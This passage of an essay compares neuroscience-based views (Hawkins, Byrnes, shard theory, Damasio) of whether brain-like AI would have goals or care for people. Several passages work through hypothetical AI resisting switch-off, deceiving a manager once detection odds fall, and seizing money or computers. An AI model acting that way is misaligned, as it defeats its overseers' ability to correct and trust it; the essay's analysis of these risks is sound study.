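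Other scientists dispute what such people feel. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the brainstem is crucial for wakefulness but distinguishes wakefulness from felt experience. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) maintains that the children's behaviour does not seem to require reflective consciousness. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* describes a consensus among neuroscientists that people need a cortex to have any subjective experience at all. If that is right, a child with almost no cortex might laugh without feeling pleasure. But she would still prefer one toy to another and press the switch to get it, and an argument about goals depends on that kind of behaviour.

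The evidence shows that structures below the cortex can produce basic emotions with little or no help from it. Hawkins's supporters must also show that the cortex cannot produce emotions without those structures, and they have less evidence for this. Guilt is not on Panksepp's list of basic emotions, and it depends partly on what the cortex has learned. The borrower's cortex was shaped by decades of reward signals, so a copy of it might still favour repayment.

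Nobody has kept a cortex awake and working without the structures beneath it, so nobody knows whether it would have goals of its own. In the closest experiments, researchers destroy the periaqueductal grey and leave the cortex in place, and the animals lose almost all spontaneous activity. Hawkins would expect this, but the same region also organises many basic actions, so the animals may have lost the ability to act rather than the desire to. And if the brainstem keeps the brain awake, a copied cortex without one might have no goals only because it was never awake. Its builders would have to supply the waking signals and decide what else to supply.

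### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reach a similar conclusion without relying on any theory of the cortex. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as violent primates. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals, but it doesn't create a wish to rule others any more than horns do. Animals got their survival instincts from natural selection, which AI systems did not go through, so the intelligence of these systems can serve whatever goals people set.

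Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. This is good evidence that an intelligent animal need not be domineering. It is weaker evidence about machines, because an orangutan has little to gain from ruling other orangutans, while a machine with a large task might gain a lot from controlling money or computers.

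Panksepp left social dominance off his list of basic emotions because he thought there was too little evidence for it, and he considered it something animals acquire. If he was right, a machine built without an inborn urge to dominate might still come to seek dominance by learning that power is useful.

Critics add that a machine might resist people without any urge to dominate or survive. Suppose it scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. There is a probability p that someone will switch it off before it finishes, and it can prevent this at a cost c, measured in the same units. Then:

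expected score if it allows the switch-off = 1 − p

expected score if it prevents the switch-off = 1 − c

Prevention scores higher whenever c is smaller than p, even if the machine doesn't fear death or dislike anyone. If c is zero, any chance of being switched off makes prevention score higher.

Defenders reply that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off once it has finished its task, and that only very careless designers would give a powerful machine an unlimited goal with no safeguards. Designers could make c in the sum large by penalising interference with the off switch, but this would work only for the kinds of interference they had thought of.

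The reply about finishing also fits only one of the two goals that Hawkins's supporters give their tools. A tool can finish answering a question, but with more time or more sensors it could always learn more about the world. The supporters answer that the steps towards an answer are only movements through a map, and disappear when the tool has no further use for them. Whether they do depends on how the tool learns. If success strengthens whatever led to it, a step that helps with many questions could become a goal in its own right. The supporters accept that a tool might pick up unwanted goals from its teachers. They propose regular tests with malicious questions and deliberate faults, which are sensible but would be unnecessary if the tool could not acquire goals.

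### A cortex with something attached

The most damaging reply to Hawkins is that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself. Even if the cortex alone is harmless, people will have to live with the whole machine, which may not be.

Builders would have a practical reason to add a reward. A system that learns only by improving its predictions has trouble choosing what to do. It can make either "I will raise my arm" or "I will keep my arm still" come true by acting accordingly, so accuracy can't show which is better. The same problem arises when the system has to decide which line of thought to follow and when to give up on it. A reward would settle such choices, but someone would have to decide what to reward.

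Hawkins illustrates how the cortex and older brain structures work together with the example of a hungry man who knows of two places to find food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The man's cortex represents both routes, and the older structures associate tigers with danger and discourage him from crossing the field. In a machine, engineers would have to build the part that does the work of these older structures. Hawkins imagines robots constructing a settlement on Mars, and critics ask how that part would judge the robots' plans. One plan might need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. A simple evaluating mechanism contains no knowledge of lubricants. It would have to learn that finding one is good because it leads to the gear, and that the gear is good because it leads to the oxygen machine.

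The robots' goals could go wrong in two ways without the cortex creating a goal from nothing. The engineers' original rule might reward something slightly different from what they wanted, just as a rule that rewards a high share price might reward fraud. Or the learned scores might drift away from the rule, so that the robots kept collecting lubricant long after they needed it.

Critics also find a contradiction in Hawkins's hopes for humanity. He identifies "us" with the model of the world in the cortex, and he wants us to use our intelligence to overcome the selfish drives of the older brain. But if the cortex has no goals, it cannot hope for a better future or object to selfishness. Hawkins could answer that the motive for overcoming a drive comes from other drives, such as curiosity or love of one's children, and that the cortex only shows where each drive leads. The borrower resists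 spending the money on herself because she also cares about her friend. This answer keeps the cortex free of goals, but it abandons the idea that reason itself opposes instinct. If it is right, a machine with several built-in drives might also use its intelligence to overcome one of them, perhaps the one its designers most wanted to keep.

Hawkins's best reply is that he never claimed a bare cortex would be enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says a useful machine also needs a physical or virtual body, goals and safeguards. He denies only that goals appear automatically as intelligence grows. A car that learned everything about its owner's habits would not one day decide it was tired of driving. Engineers can choose a machine's goals, keep them narrow and test them, which nobody could do for the goals evolution gave people. He still worries about people misusing AI and, above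 all, about machines that copy themselves, and he wants governments to regulate them.

This reply answers the claim that a clever enough machine must come to want power. It doesn't show that engineers know how to write the machine's goals, and Hawkins's favourite safeguard makes that problem look easier than it is. He points out that his car follows his directions until he is about to hit something, then brakes by itself. The brake works partly because the car has no goal that bypassing it would serve. An intelligent machine might have such a goal, and a simple safeguard would be unlikely to stop it unless the machine also had some reason to leave the safeguard alone.

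## The view that a brain-like learner would reason like a human without human concern

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, divides the brain much as Hawkins does but reaches the opposite conclusion about the danger. He thinks someone will eventually build a brain-like learner. He expects the machine to have motives unlike any person's and no concern for human welfare, unless its designers make a particular effort to prevent this. It could predict how guilty a borrower would feel about an unpaid loan, but it would repay its own debts only when that was useful.

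### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether their parts have to learn their function. The Learning Subsystem starts life untrained and at first produces little more than random twitches. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, amygdala and striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia), and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes lay down its circuits, which produce reflexes and innate drives. The amygdala and striatum lie beneath the cortex, but Byrnes groups them with it because, on his account, they learn as it does.

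An article in the magazine Asterisk compares the Steering Subsystem to a teacher that evolution built into the same brain as the learner. Squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to manage friendships because their brainstems reward different things. Engineers can likewise train one algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing what it observes and what it is rewarded for.

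The teacher has to work before the learner knows anything. A young mouse should run from a hawk the first time it sees one. Its genes cannot connect the escape reaction to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent hawks, because no neurons there represent hawks until the mouse has learned about them, and which neurons will do so is not fixed in advance. Byrnes argues that this is why mammals have a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem. A circuit there that responds to a dark shape expanding overhead can connect directly to the escape reaction.

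Planning needs both subsystems. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to help a colleague with a difficult report or to mislead him and take the credit. Her cortex has learned how the office works, so it can produce a plan and predict what would follow. Other learned circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, predict how the Steering Subsystem will react to the plan. One estimates how good or bad the plan is overall, and others predict particular reactions such as crying or goosebumps. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with what it detects about her body and surroundings, and sends back a reward signal. She pursues the plan if the signal is good, and otherwise drops it and thinks of another. The assessors then learn from their prediction errors.

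In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from the desires that this process creates. A desire, such as the borrower's wish to repay her friend, is a learned idea that came to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. Byrnes adds that a desire fades if it stops predicting reward. If he is right, the borrower cannot keep a value for long unless some drive continues to support it.

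Several findings fit this picture. According to Asterisk, a 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the detailed genetic instructions applied there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so even a small brain may train many assessors separately. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, and the correction stops when the bird sings to a mate. The Asterisk article is admiring of the theory but calls it far from validated in its details. The findings are stronger evidence for a teacher with many signals than for a cortex that starts out untrained.

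### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes suspects that a very simple teacher might be enough to produce an intelligent machine. The cortex, striatum and some closely related regions make up about 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He takes this as a sign that flexible intelligence comes mainly from a larger learner.

Some drives are probably still necessary. His main candidate is curiosity, because a learner that knows nothing has no reason to explore unless something rewards exploring. It might also need a drive to pay attention to people, speech or technology. Otherwise, it could spend its time finding ever finer patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human babies seem to have such a drive, since faces hold their attention from birth. The machine could perhaps do without these drives later. When trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it would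 look for new information because it had learned that new information helps.

The other human drives include hunger, pain, disgust and awe, along with the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness. Designers could also invent drives that no animal has ever had, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

Byrnes expects any working machine to have the drives needed for intelligence, because a project that left them out would fail. He also expects builders to add drives of their own invention, because that is the obvious way to get useful work out of a machine. A company that wants profit, for example, will reward the machine for making it. Builders have no comparable incentive to include guilt or loyalty. Someone would first have to work out how these instincts operate in people and then persuade the builders to install them.

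Byrnes worries most about the invented drives. A drive to increase a bank balance would probably work well while the machine knew only ordinary ways of earning money. A more capable machine might take out huge loans or break into the bank's computers, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it. A drive to do whatever the supervisor wants sounds safer, but he says nobody knows how to write one.

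Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require social instincts, because people with very different social drives all have general intelligence. The examples are autistic people, people with schizophrenia, a patient known as S.M. who has no amygdala, and high-functioning sociopaths. These cases are good evidence that no single social drive has to have its usual strength, but weaker evidence that a mind could do without all of them, since everyone on the list grew up among people and learned language from them. A machine that learned from books and recordings might not need any interest in company, but no human case can show whether this is true.

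### Concern and the fear of being caught

A small calculation separates an agent that cares about the colleague from one that only behaves well. Suppose that helping him earns the agent 6 points of reward and deceiving him earns 10. Helping raises his welfare by 5 and deceiving lowers it by 8. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to his welfare for its own sake. Then:

value of helping = 6 + 5w

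value of deceiving = 10 − 8w

The agent helps when 6 + 5w is greater than 10 − 8w, which is true when w is above 4/13, or about 0.31. If w is 0.5, helping is worth 8.5 and deceiving is worth 6. If w is 0.2, helping is worth 7 and deceiving is worth 8.4, so an agent with a little concern would still deceive him.

Now take an agent with w at zero that loses 20 points if anyone catches it. If the chance of being caught is p, then:

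value of helping = 6

value of deceiving = 10 − 20p

This agent helps only while p is above 0.2. At a p of 0.3 it helps, and a manager would see no difference between it and the caring agent, with w at 0.5. If it then thinks of a better lie that cuts p to 0.1, deceiving is worth 8 and it deceives the manager. The caring agent would still help if it thought of the same lie, because it preferred helping even when there was no penalty.

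Both agents can predict the colleague's reaction equally well. The indifferent one needs that prediction to lie to him, because it has to know what he will believe. Making it more intelligent would improve its lies without raising w. This would be an example of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

A large enough reward can also outweigh concern for others. If deceiving earned 100 points, the agent would help only if w were above 7.2. People know this about each other, so few employers would leave even a kind stranger alone with a large sum of money.

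### How a fixed circuit could respond to other people

To build an agent with w above zero, designers need something in its reward that responds to how people are doing. A similar problem arose in human evolution. If the colleague hints over lunch that the employee's work is careless, the employee feels hurt, but her brain represents the hint only as a pattern of activity in her cortex. Her genes could not specify in advance which neurons would carry it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, a term from cognitive science for the question of how symbols get connected to what they stand for.

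Baby geese suggest how a brain might solve a simpler version of this problem. During a few hours on their first day, they become attached to a large object nearby, usually their mother, and then follow it around. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that a crude detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains a Thought Assessor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at, after which the training stops permanently. Because the detector is crude, goslings sometimes become attached to boots or boxes, but the assessor learns the particular object in detail, and the genes specify where its output goes. Byrnes considers this plausible but doesn't claim to know that geese work this way.

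*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sets out the longer chain of steps he needs for people. It begins with inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. When one responds, it switches on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that roughly means "I am thinking about another person". A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when the employee merely thinks about her colleague, even if he is at home.

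The circuit also has to detect what he is feeling. Byrnes suggests that the signal turns the employee's attention away from sensations in her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the part of her cortex that represents bodily feelings represents whatever best fits her other thoughts, which are about her colleague. If he looks tense, it represents tension. Another predictor, trained throughout her life to match her own feelings of tension to her body's actual state, now responds to his tension. The Steering Subsystem therefore receives signals for "another person" and "tense" together, and it can react to the pair without any concept of a colleague or a report.

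How it reacts depends on two more settings. One registers whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy, and the other how much the encounter matters to her. In simplified form:

social reward = (friend or enemy) × (importance) × (how pleased the other person seems)

The circuit that makes people kind could also make them spiteful, because the first term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. In the office calculation, w corresponds roughly to the first two terms multiplied together. If the employee came to see her colleague as an enemy and w fell to −0.5, helping him would be worth 3.5 to her and deceiving him would be worth 14.

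Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors that extend them, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. Animal evidence fits his proposal but also fits other explanations. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* reports that rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes accepts that a simpler mechanism might explain this behavior, such as contented rats making a squeak that other rats find rewarding.

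### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks that this one circuit produces several kinds of motive. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend seems to suffer. The effect reverses for an enemy, so the enemy's misfortune is pleasant.

Approval Reward arises because the circuit responds strongly when someone turns to face the employee, meets her eye or says her name, which is usually when that person is thinking about her. She therefore learns to want her colleague to be pleased with her, as well as pleased in general. Byrnes traces much of pride, shame, status-seeking and respect for rules to this reward. It might also explain why the borrower returns things when nobody is there to praise her. She can imagine her parents' approval, and Byrnes holds that imagining it is rewarding too, so the value continues to be reinforced. People can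 even care what a fictional character would think of them.

In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he thinks both rewards are weak in sociopaths. In other people they vary separately. Someone who hardly notices strangers in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would end up wanting admiration more than other people's happiness.

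Neither reward tracks welfare exactly. Sympathy Reward responds to how someone seems to be doing, so an agent can relieve its discomfort by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or not really suffering. Suppose an agent could deceive the colleague without being punished, and he would never find out and would stay as cheerful as before. If the agent registered only his feelings, it would see no loss to him. Deceiving him would be worth 10 to it and helping him 6 + 5w, so it would help only if w were above 0.8, rather than 0.31.

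Approval has no moral content of its own. One critic of *Social drives 2* argues that approval can keep people enforcing a rule once the rule exists, but cannot explain how the rule began. Sympathy might explain rules against hurting people, but people also punish harmless offences such as wearing the wrong clothes. Byrnes answers that some social patterns start for reasons unrelated to approval and then continue because of it. This seems likely, and it means that a machine with Approval Reward would come to value whatever the people it admired valued, so it might take pride in a good swindle if it admired swindlers.

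### Why Byrnes doubts that these rewards would be enough

By 2026 Byrnes was asking what would happen if engineers actually put these rewards into a powerful machine. He was not reassured.

Sympathy alone motivates a person to make others feel good, whatever those others say they want. It gives a person some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. A machine with strong sympathy and nothing to balance it might put everyone on a heroin drip, or replace humanity with something easier to keep happy. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually prevents this in humans. Most people would be ashamed to drug a friend, and they take pride in respecting other people's choices.

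He thinks there must be some strength of Sympathy Reward that should make the machine kind but not tyrannical, since an extremely weak one would do nothing and an extremely strong one would overwhelm everything else. But nobody knows what that strength is, and the useful range might be narrow.

The desire for approval has a different weakness. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, which works because he might really be caught. A machine far more capable than the people around it could make the chance of being caught so small that the thought never arose. If it wanted admiration, it could also change people's minds until they adored it. On this view, the desire for approval keeps order among people of similar power but would do little to restrain an agent that held all the power.

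Byrnes himself gives a good reply to this. He worries about saying something false even when the listener would not mind, and he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. So his honesty seems to depend more on pride in being honest than on fear of exposure. Someone who wants to live up to the standards of an admired fictional character gains nothing by deceiving that character. Some rulers have also stayed fairly restrained through decades of great power, but even they had colleagues and rivals, so their example may not extend to a machine that had neither. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

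Byrnes is unsure what the right way is. If a machine learned its virtues by seeking one person's approval, it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest would affect that person's reaction immediately. He would rather give it an inborn dislike of being confused. It might then admire clear thinkers and come to take pride in being one and in sharing what it found out. His favourite plan is to build such a blunt, truth-seeking machine and ask it how to make the world safe from other AI. He expects the plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

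### Whether human values need such specific drives

Some researchers think Byrnes assumes more dedicated machinery than empathy requires. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict its own rewards. Seeing a colleague humiliated resembles being humiliated, so a predictor trained on the learner's own humiliation would also respond to the colleague's. If he is right, a brain-like learner would develop some affective empathy without a mechanism built for it.

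In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, yet a person can love one and dislike the other. A learner that lost reward when it was humiliated, but not when its colleague was, would soon learn the difference. This is persuasive for a machine that never stops learning, though a machine whose training ended early might keep confusing its colleague's humiliation with its own. Byrnes's own circuit depends on a similar confusion. He suggests that the confusion survives because the predictor learns only while the employee is attending to her own body, so thinking about her colleague never corrects it. A machine would need a similar arrangement for its empathy to last.

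A larger challenge comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. They hold that human values are learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship" shard that favours seeing friends.

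Pope and Turner think that the inborn part of this process is crude. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* describes their example of a baby who likes juice and learns first to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to keep track of where it might be. An adult's values would come from a long series of lessons like these, without a detailed inborn set. So a machine might develop something close to human values from a few simple rewards and the right upbringing, without anyone having to decode the hypothalamus.

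Both sides describe the brain in nearly the same way. *Shard Theory: An Overview* also describes hardwired reward circuits below the cortex and a neocortex that begins with random connections. Pope and Turner had argued, as Byrnes does, that genes cannot locate learned concepts such as "death" in order to make people fear them. The two sides disagree about how detailed the inborn rewards are. The example of the smile supports the simple version less than it seems to, because something had to make the smile rewarding in the first place. If people are born liking smiles, they already have a social drive, and a machine that earned reward only for profit would lack it. If the baby learned to like smiles because they came with milk and warmth, a machine would need its own equivalents of milk and warmth, and would have to keep getting them from people who smiled.

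The same article on whether shard theory is true for humans accepts that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning, such as conditioning. But it finds that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local than the theory implies. A person who adopts a principle and applies it in new situations seems to be doing more than strengthening habits one at a time.

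Others think culture plays a larger part in making people kind. Children absorb a great deal from the people around them, such as grammar, without being rewarded for each lesson, and perhaps they absorb kindness the same way. Byrnes answers that people imitate because they want to, either because someone has shown them how to get a thing they already wanted or because they admire that person. He adds that no society consists of people who are kind because it has never occurred to them to be cruel. His point about kindness is fair, since a child can understand a custom perfectly and still choose to break it. But even if drives explain why people adopt values, culture could still explain most of what those values are. A machine given only the drives might then turn out quite unlike a decent adult.

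Critics also dispute the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people, to argue against shard theory, which holds that values come from experience and a few crude rewards. If people inherit part of what they value, that theory looks incomplete. Byrnes replies that "learning from scratch" allows for a lot of inborn structure. An artificial network with a carefully designed layout still learns from scratch if its connections begin at random. He also thinks that inborn drives change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty. Inherited differences in values could come from differences in the strength of these drives, so evidence that values are heritable does not settle whether the cortex starts untrained.

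The dispute matters less for the machine than for the theory of the brain. If the human cortex does contain some inborn tendency towards fairness, engineers who started with random connections would leave that out too, and their machine would have even less in common with people. But if Byrnes is wrong about the premise, copying the drives of the Steering Subsystem might not be enough to produce human concern.

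Byrnes's forecast applies only to machines that learn the way a brain does. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which gives them a different route to human-like behaviour. Byrnes doubts that they will reach general intelligence and expects developers to end up building something more like a brain. Asterisk acknowledges that his model has little relevance to AI safety if general intelligence doesn't require a brain-like design.

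### Building in a drive to care

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". LeCun, who had argued alongside Zador that AI need not want to dominate, proposed building hardwired objectives into AI systems. In Byrnes's terms, both men want to choose what goes into the Steering Subsystem. LeCun's general design for AI also has much in common with Byrnes's picture of the brain.

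Maternal care is an attractive model because a mother looks after someone far less capable than she is, often with nothing in return. But an instinct has to start from something a fixed circuit can detect. If the circuit rewarded only an end to crying, a parent could get the reward by feeding the baby or by leaving the room. Human parents have other drives and knowledge that make leaving unattractive. Byrnes doubts that love would need engineering principles very different from those behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, so a maternal machine would face the same difficulties as a sympathetic one. A mother also overrules her child for the child's own good, which adults might not welcome from a machine.

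Hardwired objectives have the advantage that designers can state them in advance. Connecting them to what the machine has learned is harder. "Do not harm people" is easy to write in English, but the machine's reward system has to respond whenever a plan would harm someone, including in ways nobody listed. This is the same symbol grounding problem, except that an engineer has to solve it instead of evolution.

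Engineers have some tools that evolution lacked. They can train programs to recognise human faces and voices, which the machine could use to detect people. They might also look inside the trained machine, find its concepts of joy or distress, and connect those concepts to the reward. Byrnes leans towards this approach, but he thinks it would work better with a detailed account of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. The engineers would also have to decide whom the machine should care about. People sometimes feel sympathy for a teddy bear but not for another person, and a machine that copied human sympathy might make the same mistakes. Byrnes would tune the machine to care about people and rely on people to care about animals.

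## The view that reasoning cannot work without emotion

Hawkins and Byrnes both expect that a machine could reason well without most human emotions. Antonio Damasio's brain-damaged patients, whom Hawkins's supporters cite, seem to be evidence against this. They could analyse a decision, often very well, but chose badly. If machines are like them in this respect, removing the feelings from a copied brain would also impair its judgement.

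### Elliot

Damasio's best-known patient is called EVR in scientific papers and Elliot in the book *Descartes' Error* (1994). He was a successful professional with a happy marriage until surgeons removed a tumour along with tissue from both frontal lobes. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the frontal lobes, near the midline. Eslinger and Damasio reported in 1985 that the rest of his brain looked normal on scans and that his "measurable" intelligence was superior.

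He did just as well on more specialised tests. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, report that he got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out the rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. He also made sound estimates and had a sound memory for the order and frequency of events. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported that he solved social problems and ethical dilemmas, described to him in words, about as well as healthy people did.

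In his own life, however, he often acted against his own interests and did not learn from the results. He divorced twice and put money into business ventures that predictably bankrupted him. According to Nerantzi, even choosing a date for a doctor's appointment could paralyse him. Because he did so well on tests, people thought he was faking his problems, but the changes were still present eight years after the operation.

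Damasio noticed that patients like Elliot also showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. He wrote that Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning "made his decision-making landscape hopelessly flat", meaning that Elliot could describe every option but none stood out to him.

Damasio's term for this condition, "acquired sociopathy", makes Elliot sound more dangerous than he was. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that such patients are more likely to hurt themselves than other people, and contrast them with two people who had suffered prefrontal damage in early childhood and behaved more antisocially. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues describe damage that occurred before 16 months of age. One boy had only mild difficulties when he started school, but by nine he generally lacked motivation and had limited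 contact with others. Elliot had decades before his injury to learn how people treat one another, which may explain why he could still answer questions about social behaviour.

The case complicates the idea that a copied cortex would want nothing. Elliot's hypothalamus and brainstem, which Hawkins would leave out, were intact, but damage to the ventromedial part of his cortex had weakened their influence on his plans. Like Rolls's proposal about the orbitofrontal cortex, this suggests that a copied cortex would contain part of what makes one plan seem better than another. Elliot also still knew what he had learned about right and wrong, but this knowledge did not reliably move him to act. The same might be true of a copy of the borrower's cortex.

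These patients' social knowledge may not be fully intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up and further out in the prefrontal cortex, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group had trouble interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A written ethical dilemma supplies the relevant facts, but in a business meeting Elliot would have had to notice that his partner looked uneasy. Some of his bad decisions may have come from a lack of information as well as feeling.

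### Somatic markers

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) explains these cases by supposing that people normally associate their options with bodily feelings, which he calls somatic markers. A somatic marker is a state of the body, or the brain's representation of one, that makes an imagined outcome seem good or bad.

Suppose the borrower once lied to a friend about money and felt sick when he found out. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that feeling. Years later, she considers falsely telling another friend that she has repaid him. As she imagines what would follow, the stored link activates the amygdala and other structures that produce emotion. Her stomach tightens, the sensory regions of her cortex register the change, and the idea of lying feels unpleasant. Damasio calls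 this the body loop. He also describes a shortcut, the "as if" loop, in which the brain produces the same sensory pattern directly, without any change in the stomach. He suspects that people use the shortcut more often. If he is right, an emulation with a crude simulated body might still have working markers.

A marker can work as a conscious alarm, or it can bias the borrower's choice without her noticing, for instance by changing the release of dopamine. Damasio also thinks that markers strengthen attention and working memory, so that she keeps the important outcomes in mind for longer.

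Markers also save work. Suppose she can think of five ways to handle the debt, each of which could turn out in four ways, each with four further consequences, for a total of 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 chains of events. If a bad feeling rules out four of the five options, she has only 16 chains left to think through. Without markers, according to Damasio, the options become "virtually equalized" and she must compare them all by logic. This is slow and error-prone, and she may fail to use what she has learned from experience. Some patients choose at random or on impulse instead.

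The hypothesis is more modest than the claim that reasoning cannot work without emotion. On Damasio's account, markers narrow the options to a manageable number, and ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can then choose among them. A computer might examine all 80 chains in an instant, so it would gain less from ruling most of them out. But it would still have to rank the 80 endings, and logic alone does not determine whether losing a friend is worse than losing money.

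### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot's difficulties were obvious in daily life, yet for years no laboratory test detected them. Bechara and Damasio's team at the University of Iowa designed a card game that could. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, each from any of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. The player does not know the pattern of penalties or when the game will end.

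| Decks | Win per card | Wins per ten cards | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (bad) | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D (good) | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Penalties are rarer and larger in deck B than in deck A, and in deck D than in deck C, but the totals within each pair are the same. Someone who chose only from the bad decks would lose an average of $25 a card, and the whole loan in about 80 cards. Players cannot calculate these losses and gains exactly as they play. Healthy people with superior memory and intelligence, asked by Bechara and colleagues to keep track aloud, could not give net figures for the decks and had to rely on a rough sense of which ones were risky.

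The researchers tested Elliot, six patients with similar damage, nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried every deck and at first returned to the bad ones, probably because those paid more. They then moved to the good decks and mostly stayed there, and the people with damage elsewhere did the same. Elliot and the six similar patients started the same way but kept going back to the bad decks. Elliot did no better on three retests, the last six months after the others, while healthy players improved with practice.

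Greed might explain this result, since the bad decks pay twice as much per card. To test that, Bechara and colleagues reversed the game so that the penalty came at once and the reward later. The immediate penalty influenced the patients more than the later reward, according to results that were unpublished at the time. The team concluded that the patients respond to immediate outcomes and neglect future ones, whether good or bad.

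A 1997 experiment tested for the markers by measuring the players' sweating through how well their skin conducted electricity. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises the results. Everyone reacted after winning or losing. Healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and began to favour the good decks. On average, both changes came before the players reported a hunch about the decks, which happened at around the fiftieth card. They could explain the game by around the eightieth. The patients never began to react before taking a card, and several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

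The patients' reactions to wins and losses show that they still had some emotion. A penalty affected them when it arrived, and they avoided the deck it came from for a few turns. But they seemed to have no reaction to the prospect of a penalty.

### What the players knew

The researchers in the 1997 experiment asked players open questions, such as what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that people know more than they reveal in answer to such questions. They had 20 students play while answering the original questions and another 20 play while answering more specific ones. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, the second group rated each deck and estimated how much it paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were.

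At every stage, most of these students could name one of the decks that had been best for them so far. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because some were still exploring or enjoyed taking risks. Nearly all of those who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Their choices could therefore be explained without an unconscious bodily signal that guided them before they knew what to do. Maia and McClelland accept that such signals might still exist. A player who can explain a choice when asked may not have used that explanation to make it.

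They also question what the skin reactions mean. In the original game, the bad decks also had the most variable results. When other researchers made a version in which the good decks varied most, players reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. The reaction may therefore reflect uncertainty, or how much is at stake, rather than a sense that the option is bad.

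The patients may instead have done poorly because they found it hard to stop choosing decks that had been profitable at first. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, of $1,250, so everyone has good reason to like it early on. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. The rearranged decks had the same long-term results, so patients who couldn't take future consequences into account should still have failed. Maia and McClelland add that every card brings its gain or loss at once, so even a player who thought only about the next card could learn to avoid the bad decks.

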